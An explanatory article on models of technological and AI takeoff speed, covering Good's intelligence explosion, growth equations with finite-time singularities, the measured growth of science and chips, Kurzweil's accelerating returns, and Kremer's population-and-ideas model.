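# Models of technological takeoff speed and feedback loops in knowledge growth

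## Takeoff, feedback loops and the ways a quantity can grow

A technological takeoff is a period in which technological capability, especially that of artificial intelligence, grows much faster than it did before. Researchers use models of takeoff to study whether such a period could happen, what would drive it and how long it would last. Most of these models start from a feedback loop, in which the output of a process later becomes an input to the same process. Knowledge has long grown this way to some degree. Engineers design new computer chips on computers, and chemists use instruments that earlier chemistry made possible. The models come from growth economics, philosophy and AI research, and their results vary widely, from a slight rise in growth that then levels off to several years' worth of AI progress in a single year.

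The best-known argument for a takeoff dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

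"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the argument leaves out a premise about how much each improvement contributes to the next. A machine slightly better than its designers can perhaps build something slightly better than itself, but the gains may shrink with each generation. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true and each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first (assuming that intelligence has a scale on which "a hundred times" means something). Chalmers also gives a case where the thesis fails, in which a 10% gain in one generation yields a 5% gain in the next, then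 2.5%, with the gain continuing to halve. Every machine in this series designs a better one, as Good said, but there is no explosion because the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the gap as a question about investment and asks how much cognitive ability a system gains when it uses its existing ability to improve itself. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, though he deliberately avoids calling it an analogy. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor in Chicago in 1942 from a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. The key number was its multiplication factor, roughly the number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. While the factor was below 1, the neutron level rose after each adjustment and then stabilised. At 1.0006, the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down.

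Some of those neutrons arrived late, from the further decay of fission products. If the pile had reached a multiplication factor of 1.0006 without them, its reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each generation takes as well as on the multiplication factor. If both stay constant and the factor is above 1, the doubling time is constant, which is ordinary exponential growth. Even with its missing premise supplied, Good's argument supports only exponential growth unless the gains rise from one generation to the next or the generations get shorter.

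### Speed, date and size

Takeoff speed is the time a takeoff takes to go from one stated level of capability or output to another. Authors choose different levels, such as the first year in which world output doubles, so a "fast" takeoff can mean different things in different papers. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), lists timescales ranging from those of computers, through hardware development and human life, to those of history. He also distinguishes a local takeoff, in one system or small group, from a global one that involves the whole economy.

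The speed of a takeoff is independent of its date. Chalmers distinguishes the two by saying that human-level AI will arrive "before long", meaning within centuries, and that the steps beyond it will come "soon after", meaning within decades. Someone could shorten either period without changing the other. Chalmers notes that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Good was wrong about the date, but his error is not evidence about how fast progress would be once such a machine existed.

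A fast takeoff can still stop early, so its speed doesn't determine its final size. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) lists limits that might stop it: the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, gaps in the training data, or some limitation in the AI that started the process. Several of these could lie far below any limit on intelligence itself. Ord notes that discussions sometimes tacitly assume the process continues all the way to the limit on intelligence, and then treat the result as omniscient or perfectly rational.

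### Putting numbers on technology

The models represent the stock of knowledge or technology as a single number, the technology level $A$. In models of AI software, $A$ usually means algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so $A$ rose 700-fold on this measure.

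The rate of progress, $dA/dt$, is how much $A$ rises per unit of time. Dividing it by $A$ gives the proportional growth rate. The doubling time is how long $A$ takes to double, which is about 14 years at a steady, continuously compounding rate of 5% a year. The 700-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency amounts to roughly nine and a half doublings in seven years, or one every nine months on average.

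The elasticity of an output with respect to an input is the percentage by which the output changes when that input rises 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more researchers produce 0.5% more discoveries a year, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5.

None of these numbers means much without a scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating system. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, and the same programs have improved exponentially when strength is measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers raises this problem for Good's argument, saying that if it succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. The conclusion is interesting only if the scale matches what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

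### The growth equation

The simplest model of technology feeding on itself is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p$$

The constant $k$ sets the pace of progress, and the growth exponent $p$ sets the shape of the curve. The exponent is an elasticity, so 1% more technology makes progress about $p$% faster. Doubling technology $A$ multiplies the rate of progress by $2^p$, which is 1.41 at $p = 0.5$, 2 at $p = 1$ and 2.83 at $p = 1.5$.

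Dividing both sides by $A$ gives a proportional growth rate of $kA^{p-1}$, and the regimes follow from there.

- If $p$ is below 1, the growth rate falls as $A$ rises. Growth is linear at $p = 0$, and slower than that when $p$ is negative. Between 0 and 1 it is faster than linear and slower than exponential.
- At $p = 1$ the growth rate stays at $k$ whatever the level of technology. This is exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time.
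- Above 1 the growth rate rises along with $A$, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Growth of this kind is superexponential. In this particular equation it is also hyperbolic, meaning that it follows a power law that reaches infinity at a finite date.

Starting from $A = 1$, the solution is $e^{kt}$ when $p = 1$, and otherwise

$$A(t) = \left[1 + (1-p)kt\right]^{1/(1-p)}$$

When $p$ is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at $t^* = 1/((p-1)k)$, and $A$ becomes infinite at that time. The table uses $k = 0.05$ per year, so all three cases start growing at 5% a year.

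| $p$ | $A$ after 20 years | $A$ after 39 years | Growth rate at year 39 | First three doublings (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.9 | 2.5% a year | 16.6, 23.4, 33.1 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 7.0 | 5% a year | 13.9, 13.9, 13.9 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1,600 | 200% a year | 11.7, 8.3, 5.9 |

The third case becomes infinite at year 40, about two weeks after it passes one million. But at year 10 the three levels are still 1.56, 1.65 and 1.78, and anyone with ten years of noisy data would struggle to tell which curve the data followed.

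Growth with an exponent above 1 can still accelerate slowly. With $p = 1.01$ and the same $k$, the quantity becomes infinite after 2,000 years. Each doubling is only 0.7% shorter than the last, so the curve would look exponential for several lifetimes.

Two other curves come up often. Logistic growth, $dA/dt = kA(1 - A/K)$, starts out close to exponential, then levels off as $A$ approaches a ceiling $K$. Double exponential growth, $dA/dt = A\ln A$ with $A$ starting above 1, has a growth rate that itself grows exponentially, but $A$ stays finite at every date.

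The double exponential shows that superexponential growth need not be hyperbolic. Ord gives a more everyday example, a measure of AI capability that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If this pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as $e^{0.05t^2}$, with $t$ in months, which is extremely fast but still finite on every date. People used to the power-law equation might mistake those first months for the start of a hyperbola.

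### What a singularity in an equation claims

A finite-time singularity is a date at which a modelled quantity becomes infinite. With $p = 1.5$, the first doubling takes 11.7 years, the second 8.3 and the third 5.9. Each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into 40 years.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen to a real quantity. Modellers typically believe that the equation will stop matching the world at some point before $t^*$. They claim that a hyperbola describes the growth better than an equally simple curve, such as an exponential, over a substantial stretch before then. If the ceiling lies many orders of magnitude above the starting point, a hyperbola could fit for only a few years and still cover most of the growth in capability. Sandberg quotes a similar view from work on critical points in physics and economics,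 where a singularity never occurs in nature but foreshadows an abrupt change of regime.

Some growth economists draw the opposite conclusion and treat the singularity as a reason to reject the equation. In one argument that Sandberg recounts, a plausible model should never give infinite knowledge at a finite future date or zero knowledge at a finite past date. Exponents above 1 violate the first condition, and exponents below 1 violate the second (the $p = 0.5$ curve in the table, run in reverse, hits zero 40 years before it starts). Only exponential growth, with an exponent of exactly 1, meets both. Sandberg replies that nobody has to assume a highly abstract model holds for all time, which seems right. Exponential growth could not continue forever either, at least for anything that uses up resources, because even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light reaches a volume of space that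 grows only with the cube of time.

Some quantities could actually become infinite without it mattering much. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. If a program improves from 99% to 100% accuracy on some set of tasks, its mean time between failures becomes infinite, though its accuracy has risen by only one percentage point. A system can have an infinite value on a narrow measure like this and still be poor at many other things.

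### A loop does not fix the growth law

The existence of a feedback loop doesn't determine $p$. When there are several loops, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each loop and then add the products. This sum plays the same role as $p$, so growth slows if the sum is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues' baseline model of AI research has two loops. In one, existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find. In the other, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. In an invented example, 1% more algorithmic efficiency directly speeds up progress by 0.3% through the first loop. It also gives 0.8% more capability, and each 1% of capability speeds up progress by 0.5%, so the second loop contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The total is 0.7. Because this is below 1, the growth rate falls over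 time, even though both loops speed up progress. If 1% more capability sped up progress by 1% instead, the total would be 1.1 and the growth rate would rise. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that the growth rate rises with no growth in outside inputs such as people and chips.

Elasticities can also change over time. A total of 1.1 might fall below 1 once some scarce input starts to hold research back, and the acceleration would then be temporary. Ord argues that whether a curve reaches a singularity depends on its entire course, so no measurement over a limited range can confirm or exclude one unless the modeller has already assumed a form for the equation. He still counts a measured elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion.

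### "Recursive self-improvement"

Much of the public argument about AI takeoff uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which Cunningham and colleagues tentatively trace to Yudkowsky's writing in 2001. People often mean different things by it, but METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI, observes in a research note that they all have in mind some feedback from AI models' capabilities to the improvement of AI models. Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk and some others count any such feedback. Other writers require either feedback strong enough to produce superexponential growth or full autonomy.

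Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic are in the last group. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes them reserving the term for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Clark later distinguished this "maximalist" sense from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI companies. Ord uses the term very broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), who surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, complain that technical terms such as "self-refine" and "self-play" also conflate very different ambitions, from a system revising its own outputs to one conducting AI research.

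Whether AI research is autonomous is a separate question from whether it is accelerating. An AI system could design its successor with no human help, and progress would still slow down if the total elasticity were 0.7. With a total of 1.1, progress would speed up even if human researchers stayed involved throughout. Readers can therefore infer little about takeoff speed from an announcement that recursive self-improvement has begun, unless the speaker explains whether they mean autonomy or acceleration. The meaning of "intelligence explosion" has also changed. Good meant machines that leave human intelligence far behind, whereas Cunningham and colleagues apply the term only to capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

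## Whether science and technology have grown exponentially

Knowledge has no agreed unit, so its growth is hard to measure. Researchers have tracked the number of scientific publications and important findings, the performance of particular technologies, and economic productivity (output per hour of work). These grow at very different rates, so an exponent that fits one may be far off for the others.

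### Publications

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, pioneered the counting of scientific output in the 1950s and 1960s. He found that the total number of scientific journals founded since 1665 had risen about tenfold every fifty years, doubling every 15 years. (Many of those journals had since closed, so the number in print was smaller.) Price concluded that science grows at a rate proportional to its existing size, meaning with a growth exponent of 1. Because people and money are limited, he thought the curve would eventually bend into an S.

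In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) made a more precise estimate. They fitted growth curves to the cumulative number of publications in four databases at once, including Web of Science, which goes back to 1900, and Microsoft Academic, which goes back to 1800 and held more than 212 million items. They found overall growth of 4.10% a year, a doubling every 17.3 years.

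However, a curve with five segments, each with its own growth rate, fitted the data better than a single exponential. Bornmann and colleagues link the segments to events such as industrialisation and the Second World War. The 4.10% is therefore an average over periods with quite different growth rates. Bad years are also hard to see in cumulative totals, because a total can't fall even if scientists publish almost nothing.

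An earlier paper by Bornmann and Mutz, also called *Growth rates of modern science* (2014), counted the works that later papers cite, by year of publication. Because authors seldom cite very old papers, this method undercounts the early literature and makes growth look faster than it was. One of the paper's fits shows strong acceleration, with growth of 0.28% a year until about 1753, 3.10% until about 1929 and 9.35% until about 2002. The same fit has output shrinking by 26% a year after 2002, most likely because the newest papers had not yet had time to collect citations.

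### Important findings

Twice as many papers need not contain twice as many discoveries. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed that the cumulative number of first-rate findings, $F$, grows only with the logarithm of the cumulative investment in science, $E$:

$$F = a \ln E$$

Under this law, raising total investment from 1,000 units to 10,000 yields the same number of first-rate findings as raising it from 10,000 to 100,000, although the second step takes ten times as much additional investment. If investment grows exponentially, the total number of first-rate findings therefore grows linearly. Sandberg adds that second-rate findings may still grow in proportion to investment. Price and Rescher could therefore both be right, with the literature doubling about every 17 years while major discoveries arrive at a steady pace.

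The law's weak point is the term "first-rate". A committee that awards a fixed number of prizes each year will produce a record of first-rate findings that grows linearly, however fast science grows. Historians who write textbooks of a fixed length may do the same.

Citation data can be used to grade findings without a panel of judges. In a widely discussed 2023 study, Michael Park and colleagues used the CD index, which measures whether a paper displaces earlier work or builds on it. The index is the average score of all later papers that cite the original paper or any of its references. A later paper scores +1 if it cites only the original, −1 if it cites both the original and its references, and 0 if it cites only the references. Park and colleagues found that the mean index for papers, measured over the first five years after publication, fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010. They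 also found a steep fall for patents.

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes this decline to database errors. If a database records no references for a paper, no later work can be counted as citing those references, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. The researchers inspected a random sample of 100 such papers and patents and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have references in the original documents.

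Such errors can create a decline if they become rarer over time. Suppose the true average index is always 0.02, but 20% of early entries lack references, and so score 1, while only 3% of later ones do. The measured average then falls from 0.22 to 0.05, a drop of 77%. Park and colleagues also compared the real citation network with a randomly rewired one, but a paper with no recorded references before rewiring has none after it and still scores 1. The rewired network can therefore show much of the same decline.

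*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the original finding with a regression that has a separate term for works without references. The term is very large, at 0.69 for papers and 0.54 for patents. With this term included, the index for papers still drifts down, though in most years before 1959 the change is too small to distinguish from zero. By 1969 the index is 0.013 below its starting level. The decline seems to remain after the correction, but it is probably much smaller than the 2023 figures implied. The average can also fall without a fall in the number of disruptive papers. If the literature doubles while the disruptive share halves, that number stays the same, which is roughly what Rescher's law would predict.

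### Chips, learning curves and S-curves

The best-known example of exponential growth in technology is Moore's law, proposed in 1965 by Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel. He first expected the number of components on a chip to double every year, then changed this to every two years in 1975. Modis (2012) writes in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that the number of transistors in Intel's microprocessors had doubled every two years since the early 1970s. This is 41% growth a year, ten times the rate for publications. Chipmakers sustained it with a growing research effort.

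Learning curves relate a technology's cost to the total number of units produced instead of to time, so they predict exponential improvement over time only while production grows exponentially. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by a fixed percentage with each doubling of the total number built. If a product's cost falls 20% per doubling and total production doubles every two years, the cost halves about every six years, which looks much like Moore's law on a graph against time. If annual production stops growing, the total takes longer and longer to double, and the cost falls more slowly. A factory that has run for ten years at constant output needs another ten to double its total, then twenty more to double it again.

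Individual technologies usually follow an S-curve, such as the logistic, whose ceiling is hard to see in advance. When a logistic curve reaches 5% of its ceiling, the exponential that matches its early growth is only about 5% higher. At 13% of the ceiling the gap is 15%, which Modis takes as the point where most people would notice the difference. At 50% the exponential is twice as high.

Successive S-curves can add up to a long exponential. If each technology improves performance tenfold over ten years before it stalls, and another then takes over and does the same, performance rises tenfold per decade for as long as the replacements keep coming. On a logarithmic scale, this looks like a staircase with equal steps. Growth is exponential only if each technology multiplies performance by a similar factor and arrives after a similar interval. If each one adds a fixed amount instead, the total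 grows linearly, and if the replacements arrive faster and faster, growth is superexponential. Sandberg reports that Meyer and Vallée (1975) found this last pattern in fields from power generation to typesetting, where small logistic curves together formed what looked like a hyperbola.

Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, thinks such cascades also have a ceiling, with the small S-curves fitting inside a larger one. For example, the stable chemical elements were discovered in four phases over three centuries. His examples are reasonable, but his estimate of how close the larger ceiling lies is much weaker. If a trend still looks exponential, its ceiling must be at least seven times higher than its present level and could be a million times higher. To get an upper limit, Modis assumes that nothing below about 10% of its final size can seriously affect society.

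For Modis's forecast of Moore's law, he relied instead on Moore's own prediction of three more generations of chips. He assumed growth was already slowing, so three generations would bring less than three full doublings, or less than an eightfold rise in transistors per chip. Poulson, the 2012 Intel processor at the end of Modis's chart, has 3.1 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor from 2022, has 80 billion. The two chips do different jobs, so the comparison is rough, but a 26-fold rise in ten years is close to a doubling every two years.

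Economic productivity has grown far more slowly than any of this. The table puts the four quantities side by side.

| Quantity | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific publications, cumulative (Bornmann and colleagues) | 4.1% a year | 17.3 years |
| First-rate findings, if Rescher is right and investment grows exponentially | falling | each about twice the last |
| Transistors per Intel microprocessor, early 1970s to about 2012 (Modis) | 41% a year | 2 years |
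| US output per hour of work since the 1940s | roughly 2% a year | about 35 years |

Over 35 years at these rates, the literature would grow fourfold, transistors per chip about 185,000-fold, and output per hour twofold. Chips could therefore improve faster than exponentially while the economy grows at an ordinary rate.

Even economic output may not have grown exponentially. Modis fitted a logistic and an exponential curve to inflation-adjusted US output and found that the logistic fitted about three times better. But the logistic has an extra parameter, which helps it fit almost any gently bending series, and total output also depends on how many people are working.

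### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil treats many of these trends as products of one process, which he described in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), and at greater length in a book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argues that biological and technological evolution both speed up because they use the results of one stage to create the next. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in improving it, which raises its growth rate. Each method eventually reaches its limits, as the vacuum tube did, but a new one replaces it and the overall trend continues.

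The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, puts this into equations. Computing power per unit cost, $V$, is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, $A$. Knowledge in turn grows in proportion to computing power:

$$V = c_1 A, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = c_2 V = c_1 c_2 A$$

This is the growth equation with $p = 1$, so knowledge grows exponentially at the rate $c_1c_2$. Kurzweil then adds the resources that society devotes to computing, $N$, and assumes that they grow exponentially too. The rate of progress now depends on resources as well as computing power:

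$$N = c_3 e^{c_4 t}, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = c_2 N V = c_1 c_2 c_3 e^{c_4 t} A$$

Dividing by $A$ shows that the proportional growth rate is $c_1c_2c_3e^{c_4t}$, which itself rises exponentially. The solution is a double exponential:

$$A(t) = A(0)\exp\left[\frac{c_1c_2c_3}{c_4}\left(e^{c_4t}-1\right)\right]$$

For example, suppose knowledge initially grows at 5% a year and resources also grow at 5% a year. After 40 years, knowledge has risen about 600-fold, compared with 7.4-fold if resources had stayed constant. After 60 years, it has risen about 200 million-fold.

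Kurzweil's main evidence is the falling price of computation. By his estimate, computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005. He fitted a double exponential to the twentieth-century data and extrapolated that $1,000 would buy $10^{16}$ calculations per second around 2023, which he estimated was enough for a functional simulation of the human brain. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card went on sale in late 2022 for $1,599 and performs about $8 \times 10^{13}$ standard-precision calculations per second. That is $5 \times 10^{13}$ per $1,000, or about 1/200 of the forecast. Lower-precision arithmetic narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Computing kept getting cheaper very quickly, but not at the accelerating rate he predicted.

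The equations also fit badly with the publication counts. If $V = c_1A$, knowledge must double as often as computing power per dollar does. Kurzweil accepts this and says that the amount of human knowledge doubles about every year, but the number of publications takes 17 years to double. He could answer that $A$ covers only knowledge about building computers, but then he would need a way to measure that knowledge that doesn't rely on computer performance.

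### Why a double exponential and not a singularity?

A growth exponent above 1 would make knowledge infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil rejects that result because matter and energy appear to be finite, and because he thinks the data match a double exponential. He also derives the double exponential from the value of networks. If a network's value to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users, its total value to $n$ users is proportional to $n \log n$. Applying the same idea to knowledge gives $dA/dt = A + A\ln A$, which has a double exponential solution.

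Kurzweil's preferred equation raises the logarithm to a power of exactly 1, which is right on the boundary. Sandberg notes that any higher power produces a finite-time singularity, including the square, as in $dA/dt = A(1 + \ln^2 A)$. A rough argument about how much people value the internet can't determine the power that precisely.

Sandberg's main objection is that the equations make resources, $N$, grow at a steady rate $c_4$ regardless of knowledge, although better technology presumably helps create the wealth that pays for more computers. If 1% more knowledge brings just 0.1% more computing resources, then $dA/dt = kA^{1.1}$, and from a starting growth rate of 5% a year, knowledge becomes infinite after 200 years. If 1% more knowledge brings 0.5% more resources, the exponent is 1.5 and knowledge becomes infinite after only 40 years.

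Kurzweil's own description of the law includes this feedback. He writes that people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and that the growing power of technology makes the economy grow. His equations leave out both links, which is why knowledge stays finite in them. Sandberg's point means that the double exponential follows from an assumption about resources that Kurzweil's argument contradicts. It doesn't prove that a singularity is coming, since research might become harder as knowledge accumulates and bring the exponent back down.

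### Milestones since the Big Bang

Kurzweil plots milestones in the history of life and technology to show that acceleration is much older than computers. One axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the other the time until the next. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line, from the two billion years between the first life and the first complex cells to the 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. He argues that the line doesn't depend on his choice of events, because fifteen lists from different sources give the same trend.

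Most of those lists came from Modis, who had collected them for two earlier articles. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he says they are much less independent than they look. Of his original fourteen, one came without dates, so he supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. The other twelve heavily influenced both. Another list was a biology professor's online class assignment. The fifteenth list, which Kurzweil added from Modis's second article, was an average of thirteen of the others. Only one list, the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", covered the whole period with its own dates.

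Even if all fifteen lists were independent, their compilers would share a more basic bias that adding more lists could not remove. People remember recent events in more detail, as Modis acknowledged in 2012 when he asked whether the acceleration might be an illusion. Suppose a historian picks events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them shrink from 9,000 to 900 to 90 years and lie on a straight line on Kurzweil's chart. A historian in 1900 with the same habits would have drawn the same line ending in 1900.

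Kevin Kelly made a related criticism in his essay "The Singularity Is Always Near", where he cited an extension of Kurzweil's line beyond its last point. Kurzweil replied in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006) that extending a line is invalid when the time axis is logarithmic. The milestone charts, he wrote, show only that change accelerated in the past. For forecasts he uses graphs with an ordinary time axis, and even then the forecaster has to check that technologies are available to sustain the trend. This answers the complaint about extrapolation but not the one about bias towards recent events. It also means that his forecasts depend on engineering judgements about the next generation of hardware and software, and much less on the supposed law.

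Modis fitted two curves to the milestones to forecast the next ones. The exponential curve predicted new milestones in about 2009, 2015 and 2018, with the gaps shrinking to days by 2022, while the logistic curve put the next one in 2033. In a later update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reports that none of the three milestones predicted by the exponential had appeared. Milestones clearly did not start arriving days apart. It is harder to say whether there were none at all, because Modis decides what counts, and someone else might well include the arrival of large language models. The logistic curve is no safer to extrapolate, since Modis concluded from its midpoint in the 1990s that the universe will end in about 15 billion years.

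## Population, technology and faster-than-exponential growth in history

Population offers a long record that depends less on the compiler's judgment than lists of milestones do. For most of history it was also a reasonable guide to what humanity could do, because better tools and crops mostly led to more people rather than richer ones. Population is also part of the oldest feedback loop that economists have modelled, in which more people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and the extra output feeds more people.

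### A doomsday in 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. Animal populations usually grow more slowly as they get crowded. The three engineers suggested that humans might do the reverse, because people communicate and cooperate, so the growth rate would rise with the number of people. Their best fit for the population $L$ in year $t$ was

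$$L(t) = \frac{179 \text{ billion}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

This is a solution of the growth equation with an exponent of about 2.01. At an exponent of 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. The curve reaches infinity on a date that von Foerster and his colleagues gave as Friday 13 November 2026, plus or minus five and a half years. Time magazine reported in 1960 that von Foerster didn't expect the population to become infinite.

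| Year | 1960 curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| October 2026 | about 1,700 | 8.3 |

The curve predicted population well for three decades, and if anything its predictions were too low. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the curve in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date. By 2000 it had fallen below the curve. In early October 2026, five weeks before the predicted date, the curve is too high by a factor of about 200.

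The margin of five and a half years assumed that the equation would continue to hold and covered only uncertainty about the date. The date is also sensitive to the choice of curve. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a similar curve reaching infinity around 2100 also fits the population data reasonably well.

### Kremer's model

The engineers had no economic explanation for their curve. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) derived nearly the same curve from two assumptions about people and ideas. His argument relies on ideas being nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same one at once. For example, a better plough takes no more work to invent if a million farmers will use it than if a thousand will.

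Let output depend on technology $A$, population $L$ and a fixed amount of land, which we can set to 1:

$$Y = A L^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per person is then $AL^{\alpha-1}$. Kremer follows Malthus in assuming that population grows until income falls back to a subsistence level $\bar{y}$, which gives

$$L = \left(\frac{A}{\bar{y}}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)} \quad\text{and so}\quad \frac{1}{L}\frac{dL}{dt} = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}$$

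If $\alpha$ is two-thirds, 1% better technology supports about 3% more people, none of them any richer.

The other assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population, and that an invention improves technology by a given percentage. Technology then grows at the rate $\delta L$, where $\delta$ is inventiveness per person. Substituting this into the previous equation gives

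$$\frac{1}{L}\frac{dL}{dt} = \frac{\delta}{1-\alpha}\,L$$

The growth rate of population is proportional to population, so $dL/dt$ is proportional to $L^2$. This growth exponent of 2 is almost exactly the value von Foerster and his colleagues had found by fitting population data.

The result still holds if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so that a given number of people produce slower and slower proportional growth. Kremer shows that the population's growth rate is then proportional to $L^{2/3}$ when $\alpha$ is two-thirds. The exponent on $L$ in the equation for absolute growth, $dL/dt$, falls from 2 to about 1.67. This still leads to a singularity, because the growing number of inventors more than makes up for the smaller proportional gains.

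Kremer's model applies to the world as a whole, or to regions with no contact between them. It does not predict that populous countries will be richer or more inventive than small ones, because ideas cross borders. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use technology from all over the world.

### A million years of estimates

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. The estimates rise from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in the year 1, 900 million in 1800 and 5.3 billion in 1990. Growth averaged 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, then 0.073% until 1600, and reached 2% in the 1960s. In his main regression, each additional billion people is associated with another 0.52 percentage points of annual growth, and predicted growth is close to zero at zero population. If technology had advanced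 independently of population, the slope should have been zero.

The early part of the record fits Kremer's line less well than the regression suggests. In 4000 BC the world had about 7 million people, and the line implies growth of about 0.004% a year, but his table gives 0.07%. Population then rose 24-fold by the year 1, and growth was still only 0.06%. These discrepancies hardly affect the regression because they are tiny in absolute terms compared with the changes after 1800. Kremer found signs of a break around 200 BC, which he thought might reflect the settlement of new land and biological evolution, or chance. The line fits much better from about the year 1000, except during the Mongol invasions, the Black Death and the wars of the 17th century.

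Isolated regions provide a test that doesn't depend on a long data series. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If they all started with similar technology and population densities, the larger regions had more inventors and should have advanced further by 1500.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 |
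|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, and mainland Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and polished stone tools. The Tasmanians had neither boomerangs nor polished stone tools, and they had lost the ability to make bone tools. On the much smaller Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to population, the four inhabited regions would have had a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in this order.

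However, four or five regions are a small sample, and they differed in much besides area, including the plants and animals available to domesticate. Kremer's numerical predictions are also fragile. He chose $\delta/(1-\alpha)$ to match the Old World's actual density in 1500, which required a value over six times the one from his regression on world population. That choice puts the Old World so close to its singularity that lowering the value by 1% would cut the predicted density from 4.85 to about 1.9. The ordering of the regions is better evidence than the numbers, and it supports a link between population and technology but doesn't establish an exponent of 2.

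### Separate eras or one accelerating law

Accelerating growth can also be described as a series of exponential eras instead of a hyperbola. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson used total world output instead of population and divided history into three eras, each with its own constant growth rate. A separate parameter determines how sharply one era gives way to the next.

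In the hunting era, output doubled every 224,000 years. Farming became dominant around 4900 BC and cut the doubling time to 909 years, about 250 times faster. The fitted doubling time for industry is 6.3 years, about 140 times faster again. World output had not reached that rate when Hanson wrote his paper and was doubling about every 15 years. His fit describes a long, gradual transition in which industry becomes dominant only in 2020.

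His model has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. His model fits better partly because it has eight adjustable parameters, while the hyperbola has only three.

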